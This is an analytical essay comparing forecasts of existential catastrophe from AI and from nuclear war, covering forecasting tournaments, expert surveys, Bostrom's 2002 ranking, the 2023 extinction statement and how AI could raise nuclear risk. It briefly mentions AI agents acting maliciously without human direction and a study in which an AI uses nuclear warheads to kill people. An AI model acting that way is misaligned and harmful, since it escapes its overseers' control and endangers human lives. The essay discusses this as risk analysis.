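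These shares are only illustrative, because dividing one median by another doesn't give the median person's view. Suppose three people put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, 4% and 10%, and the chance of extinction at 1%, 0.04% and 5%. The medians are 4% and 1%, which gives a share of 25%, but the three people's own shares are 50%, 1% and 50%. The direction of the difference is probably right, since it appears in all three groups and fits the evidence that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

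All three groups rated extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. But the 2008 estimates for both risks are about thirteen times those of the 2022 superforecasters, so these two groups would disagree sharply about how worried to be.

Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' is about five times theirs, so Hadshar's claim that they agree on the ratios between risks doesn't hold for this pair. Their nuclear estimates are close, at 0.1% for Ord and 0.074% for the superforecasters. Nearly all the difference comes from AI, where his 10% is 26 times their 0.38%. Some of that gap must come from his wider definition and slightly longer period, but nobody can say how much without knowing how he would divide the 10%.

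### Problems with the estimates

The experts chose to take part and may not be typical of their fields. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another quotes the tournament report as saying that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat. Only 9% of the superforecasters had. This may well have raised the experts' AI figures, but it explains less well why the superforecasters also ranked AI above nuclear war as a cause of extinction.

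The experts' estimates of 3% for AI and 0.55% for nuclear war also come from different people. Only 29 AI specialists and 13 nuclear specialists answered the extinction questions, and perhaps people who study a danger tend to overrate it. Estimates from outsiders help to check this. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) reports that experts in other fields put the chance of extinction from AI at 2%. Experts from outside the nuclear field put the chance of nuclear extinction at 0.19%. If anything, AI's lead is proportionally larger among outsiders than among specialists.

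Mandel concludes that experts and the public both regard AI as the greatest risk, but the public's answers don't support this. In the tournament's public survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 2% for both AI and nuclear weapons. The public's percentages also don't mean much, because the estimates fell by a factor of about a million when the organisers asked for odds (1 in so many) instead. A member of the institute's staff thought the wording would affect experts and superforecasters less, but the tournament did not test this.

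Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. No nuclear catastrophe on this scale has happened, so some participants used the rule of three. Under this rule, if something hasn't happened in *n* years, we can be about 95% confident that its yearly chance is below 3/*n*. For the 77 years from 1945 to 2022, that gives a ceiling of about 4% a year. A yearly risk that high would make a catastrophe before 2100 almost certain, so the rule excludes very little. Other participants counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki, or near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis. One team wrote that the choice of base rate could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

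For AI, forecasters don't even have a record of years without a catastrophe to count, because the systems in question did not exist. Karger concedes that researchers don't know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. Most of the evidence on good forecasting comes from questions where the true probability is between 20% and 80%.

Skilled forecasters can disagree enormously even about a narrow nuclear question. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), eight of them estimated in March 2022 the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The highest estimate was 0.02%, and the lowest was four million times smaller.

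In a later survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. Yet the superforecasters of 2022 had given a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity, around 800 million people, by 2050. The second event would kill about eighty times as many people and can hardly happen without the first, so it should be much less likely, even with five more years in which to happen. The two groups were not the same people, and the war in Ukraine was new in 2022, but a nuclear figure that varies this much can't support a very precise comparison with AI.

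### Whether the forecasters learned anything

The tournament paid people to persuade one another, but neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the version published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. The researchers think participants may have been looking for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, on questions too far in the future for the results to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

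The Forecasting Research Institute then studied a smaller group of 22 people, some concerned about AI and some sceptical, and reported the findings in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but Karger says even the best of these would be expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

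The two sides nearly agreed, however, about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, meaning either extinction or the loss of half the population together with a large drop in wellbeing, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, and even these sceptics might put AI near the top of a ranking with no time limit.

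Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Across four measures of that progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. The superforecasters had also put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at only 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

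The superforecasters' fears depended on how fast they expected AI to advance. In a survey after the tournament, their median estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. If in 2022 they had expected faster progress, they would probably also have given AI a higher chance of causing a catastrophe. Their estimate for catastrophe only needed to double for AI to rank above nuclear war as a risk of both catastrophe and extinction.

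Over all 38 resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so the results don't show that the experts were right about extinction. On a question due in 2030, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and the experts gave 9%.

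Karger justifies publishing such numbers by arguing that policy debates already assume these risks are large enough to matter, usually without anyone giving a figure, and that explicit forecasts at least show where people disagree. Williams and colleagues give an example from 1961, when American military planners put the chance of success at the Bay of Pigs at 30% but described it to President Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean the odds were good.

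The tournament's results support Karger on this. Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same tiny chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, so the experts were not simply alarmed by everything. For nuclear weapons, the experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe was twice the superforecasters', but their estimate of the chance of extinction was seven times as high. The institute suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about whether a war would happen.

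### Newer surveys

AI has since moved ahead at the lower threshold as well. Mandel collected forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, in July 2023. Users gave a 41% chance that, if a global catastrophe happened, AI would be the cause, and a 33% chance that it would be nuclear war. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the AI figure had been between 20% and 30%. But different sets of users answered each question, and the figures for AI, nuclear war, biotechnology, climate and nanotechnology add up to 109%.

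The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked the same people about the risk of catastrophe from AI and from any cause. A catastrophe again meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Respondents considered two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 under slow progress and a 10% chance under rapid progress. Under rapid progress, the median for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%.

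The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent, which avoids the problem of dividing medians. The median expert attributed 67% of the risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. There was no separate question about nuclear war, but anyone who attributes two-thirds of the risk to AI has at most a third left for everything else. In the rapid case, then, at least half of the experts must rank AI above any nuclear war that AI did not cause. In the slow case, nuclear war could rank above or below AI, depending on how much of the remaining 70% belongs to pandemics and other dangers.

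Experts who gave AI a large share of the risk argued that it is becoming so involved in every possible cause of catastrophe that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Someone who takes that view may count a nuclear war started by an AI system as an AI risk, which raises AI's share without making nuclear war any less likely.

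## How nuclear war is used to argue for priority on AI risk

People who warn about AI often bring up nuclear war without estimating how likely either catastrophe is. They may mean that AI could do as much harm as a nuclear war, that an AI catastrophe is at least as likely as a nuclear one, or that preventing an AI catastrophe deserves as much public effort as preventing nuclear war. None of these claims implies the others.

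A disaster can be extremely harmful without being likely. One of Bostrom's bangs is a particle accelerator experiment that destroys everything in the galaxy, which would be far worse than a nuclear war but seems impossible according to current physics. A likely disaster can also be fairly mild. And the case for public effort depends on something else as well, which is how much the effort would help:

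benefit of extra effort = probability of disaster × harm × share of the probability that the effort removes

Even if AI were a tenth as likely as nuclear war to cause a disaster of the same size, work on AI risk would deserve as much extra money if each dollar removed ten times as large a share of the risk. But if nobody knew how to make AI safer, that work might deserve less money even if AI were the greater danger.

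### Bostrom's advice in 2002

Bostrom did not use nuclear war to argue for work on AI. He called reducing the risk of nuclear Armageddon "a well-recognized priority" and said he had nothing to add to the large literature on it. He wrote that a million dollars could make a vast difference to research on existential risks but would be "like a drop in the ocean" if spent on world peace. He also recommended cheap measures against risks near the bottom of his list, such as more funding for asteroid mapping and a public watchdog for hazardous physics experiments.

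This argument depends on which risks people neglect, and that has changed. Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, called 2023 the year that extinction risk from AI "went mainstream", with mentions by 10 Downing Street and in a White House strategy document. Nuclear arms control, meanwhile, has lost its largest donor. Bostrom's reasoning could now favour nuclear risk over AI in some cases.

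Bostrom's advice on AI itself was to develop superintelligence early. He thought it was probably impossible to stop the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but possible to influence the order in which technologies arrived. He proposed slowing down the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against other dangers, a policy he called differential technological development. He put superintelligence in the second group. He argued that we would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, but that once we had it, it could advise us on policy and help us develop defences against nanotechnology sooner. He thought getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

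Suppose, with invented numbers, that each technology has a 10% chance of causing extinction, but that the risk from nanotechnology falls to 2% if superintelligence comes first. The chances of surviving both are:

- nanotechnology first: 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%
- superintelligence first: 0.90 × 0.98 = 88%

A superintelligence can protect us only if it is safe. Bostrom knew that it might not be, and the 10% risk allows for this. A more doubtful assumption is that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If hurrying raised its risk to 20%, the chance of survival would fall to 0.80 × 0.98, or 78%, and waiting would be better. In this example, hurrying is worthwhile only if it keeps the risk from superintelligence below about 17%.

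The argument is much weaker when the other danger is nuclear war. On Ord's figures of 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war, a superintelligence that eliminated the nuclear risk would improve our chances by only about 0.09 percentage points. Hurrying would do more harm than good if it raised the risk from AI by more than that, unless it also reduced other risks.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, make a similar objection to Ord's book. Ord considers AI the largest risk of the next hundred years, but he recommends research on building AI that shares our goals rather than delaying or stopping AI development. Cremer and Kemp see this as supporting "a particularly existentially risky course of action".

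### Musk's remark and the survey of language researchers

On 3 August 2014, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and urged people to be "super careful" with AI, which he called "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduces this tweet and another in which Musk hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but thought it increasingly probable that they were.

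ABC News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014) reported that Musk made the remark after reading Bostrom's 2014 book, which was not yet out in the United States. It also said that he feared AI more than nuclear war, which is a stronger claim than the one he wrote. "Dangerous" can refer to harm, likelihood or both, and "potentially" suggests that he was thinking mainly of how much harm AI could do. Of the well-known comparisons, this one has the clearest link to Bostrom, but to the 2014 book rather than the 2002 paper, which ranked nuclear war above superintelligence.

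Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) used nuclear war as a measure of harm in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of people who study natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's chatbots. In May and June 2022, they asked whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". They reported answers from 327 active researchers, and 36% of those who took a side agreed or weakly agreed.

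Respondents were not asked how likely such a catastrophe was, and someone who put the chance at 1% could reasonably call it plausible. Agreeing also doesn't imply a belief in extinction, since an all-out nuclear war would probably leave many survivors. The sample was only about 5% of eligible researchers, and 58% of respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's main professional association.

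Some respondents objected that the comparison with all-out nuclear war was far too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% understates how many researchers are seriously concerned about harm from AI. Other respondents objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions at all, because people choose the training data, the design and the uses.

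A later survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asked about concern without mentioning nuclear war. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people overstate such risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth held both views, apparently because they thought a risk could deserve attention even if it was smaller than people claimed.

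### The 2023 statement

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It calls on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside" other dangers to whole societies, including nuclear war and pandemics. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

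This is a claim about public effort. It depends on there being some risk of extinction from AI, but it includes no estimate of how large that risk is, or of whether AI is more or less likely than nuclear war to cause a catastrophe. The word "alongside" does not strictly mean that the risks deserve equal effort.

The publicity went further. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", which sounds like a claim about the size of the risk. In the same release, Dan Hendrycks, the organization's director, said the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed "the same level of effort". In *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, Bove (2023) wrote in Fortune that the signatories considered the threats on par.

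Bruce Schneier, a security expert who signed the statement, found the coverage surprising. Two days later, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he wrote that he did not think AI could cause human extinction, which was the statement's reason for making AI risk a priority. He had signed because he grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, and thought that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction".

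The statement was short so that people who disagreed about the details could all sign it. Hendrycks told Roose (2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*) that a long menu of proposals would have diluted the message. The organizers first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and it then reached the major AI companies. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated it, according to openparliament.ca.

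None of these accounts, nor the statement's preamble or press release, links the statement to Bostrom's 2002 paper. The signatories did not need the paper to make the comparison with nuclear war, since people had treated nuclear war as the model of human extinction for decades. Some also knew the nuclear danger well, including Alan Robock, a climate scientist known for his work on nuclear winter, and Angela Kane, a former United Nations head of disarmament.

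Lazar and colleagues objected that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They thought most signatories believed that runaway AI was still some way off and would need a major scientific advance, so AI's existing harms deserved more weight. Urgency is a good reason to treat nuclear and AI risk differently, and in 2023 the war in Ukraine made the nuclear danger look immediate. But AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so the objection is now weaker. Preparing for a danger can also take years, which is a reason to start early.

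### LeCun and Coxon

In September 2026, Axios quoted two opposing comparisons. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, called any estimate of the probability of doom from AI a wild guess, but said doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Jacob Coxon of Anthropic wrote of AI development that "no other human activity poses this level of danger".

LeCun's claim is about likelihood. If a "nuclear Holocaust" means a war that kills a large part of humanity, the superforecasters of 2022 agreed that AI was less likely to cause a catastrophe on that scale, but they thought it was about half as likely, not "a lot less". If he means extinction, they disagreed with him. Coxon's "level of danger" could combine likelihood and harm, so both remarks could be true if nuclear war is more likely but AI is much more likely to kill everyone.

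LeCun and Coxon probably disagree about more than wording, but neither quotation includes a reason for its ranking. LeCun's remark also needs some defence, because if every estimate of the risk from AI is a wild guess, it is hard to be confident that this risk is much lower than the risk of nuclear war.

### The lack of precedent

One reason to take nuclear war more seriously than AI risk is that we know how nuclear weapons kill people. Two of them destroyed cities in 1945, and there have been several near misses since, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists in Washington in February 2026. Participants described the catastrophic risks of using nuclear weapons as "certain and comparatively well-understood", and those of AI as uncertain and changing.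 By "certain" they presumably meant the effects of the weapons, not that a war would happen.

This contrast is strong for a catastrophe but much weaker for extinction. Hiroshima shows how a bomb can destroy a city, but no event has shown how a nuclear war could kill everyone.

A lack of precedent does not make a risk small. Only a surviving humanity can have a historical record, so ours would contain no human extinctions even if the danger had been high. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that most serious existential risks have no precedent and that we cannot learn to manage them by trial and error.

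But this reply only shows that the risk from AI could be large. Ranking it above nuclear war would require an argument about what advanced AI systems are likely to do. Milder events can sometimes help people estimate a risk. Bostrom noted that scientists can use small meteor impacts to estimate the chance of large ones. AI agents have already acted maliciously without human direction, according to Axios, and such incidents are evidence that people can lose control of AI. It is much less clear how to use them to estimate the probability of extinction, because a more capable system may behave differently, whereas a larger meteor obeys the same physics.

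### Overlapping causes

Ranking nuclear war and AI separately also assumes that they are separate risks. Leslie was already worried in 1996 about computers controlling nuclear weapons, and the AI in the RAND study used the world's warheads as one way to kill people. AI could also make an ordinary nuclear war more likely without having any goals.

The Federation of American Scientists describes several ways AI could make nuclear war more likely. AI could misread data from early-warning sensors or give leaders bad advice during a crisis. It could help an attacker find a country's hidden missiles, and that country might then feel it had to use them before losing them. It could also speed up decisions, leaving diplomats less time to calm things down. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was false, a judgment that a faster system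 might leave nobody time to make.

AI could also reduce nuclear risk. Participants at the Washington meeting suggested using it for maintenance, analysing surveillance data and helping to verify agreements.

An invented example shows how the overlap can affect a ranking. Suppose there is a 3% chance of a nuclear catastrophe that AI did not cause, a 2% chance of one that it did, and a 4% chance of some other AI catastrophe, and that at most one of these happens. The total risk is 9%, but its division depends on where we count the nuclear war that AI caused:

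| | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as a nuclear risk | 5% | 4% |
| Counted as an AI risk | 3% | 6% |
| Counted as both | 5% | 6% |

Moving the war from one heading to the other changes the ranking but not the actual risk. Counting it under both headings and adding them up gives 11%, which overstates the total because it counts the shared 2% twice. Some policies don't depend on the ranking. For example, a rule that keeps AI out of launch decisions would reduce the shared 2% under either heading.

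Despite the overlap, the two problems differ in that governments built and controlled nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. Shortly before the 2023 statement, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Participants at the Washington meeting doubted that this model would suit AI. Even if AI risk deserves as much effort as nuclear war, it may require different methods.

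### Objections to Bostrom's classification

In a paper first posted in 2021, Cremer and Kemp say they think the problem begins with the definition of existential risk. They trace this definition to a "techno-utopian approach" that values a future of technologically enhanced beings and gives great weight to the enormous number who might live. They note that Bostrom's definition puts extinction in a nuclear war in the same category as a billion years in which people live sustainably and equally but without major technological progress. They doubt that many people would see these as morally equivalent.

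Bostrom could reply that two outcomes can belong to the same category without being equally bad. A stronger form of the criticism applies to his 2002 rule of thumb, which was to maximize the probability of avoiding existential disaster. Under that rule, lowering the chance of permanent stagnation by one percentage point is worth as much as lowering the chance of extinction by the same amount. This problem doesn't affect his ranking of nuclear war above superintelligence, because that ranking is based only on extinction, which Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid.

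Concern about extinction doesn't depend on the techno-utopian approach. Suppose someone has no wish for anyone to become posthuman, but wants eight billion ordinary people to go on living on Earth for 100,000 years, and values future lives only 1% as much as present ones. They would still value that future as much as 1,000 years of life for everyone now alive, which is far more than those people have left. They would therefore have a strong reason to prevent extinction.

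Cremer and Kemp also object to how researchers rank the risks. They argue that looking for a single cause that could kill everyone favours speculative dangers such as AI, because nobody can yet rule out the ways they might do it. Researchers have far more data on climate change, so they can set limits on what it is likely to do. Bostrom's 2002 list partly supports this objection. Nuclear war is second on the list and is not speculative, but first place goes to nanotechnology that did not yet exist, and third to the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in.

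AI may have overtaken nuclear war in estimates of existential risk partly because we know less about it. Scientists have studied nuclear war for decades and found no likely way for it to kill everyone, which is a good reason to lower the estimate for nuclear war. Nobody can study a superintelligence in the same way, so estimates of its risk depend much more on argument. But ignoring a danger until the evidence is good would be a mistake if the evidence might arrive too late.

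Cremer and Kemp would ask how much something adds to the overall chance of extinction, including through its effects on other dangers, rather than whether it is an existential risk. This approach handles the overlap between AI and nuclear war better than separate rankings do, but it is harder because researchers would need to estimate how the dangers affect each other as well as how likely each one is.
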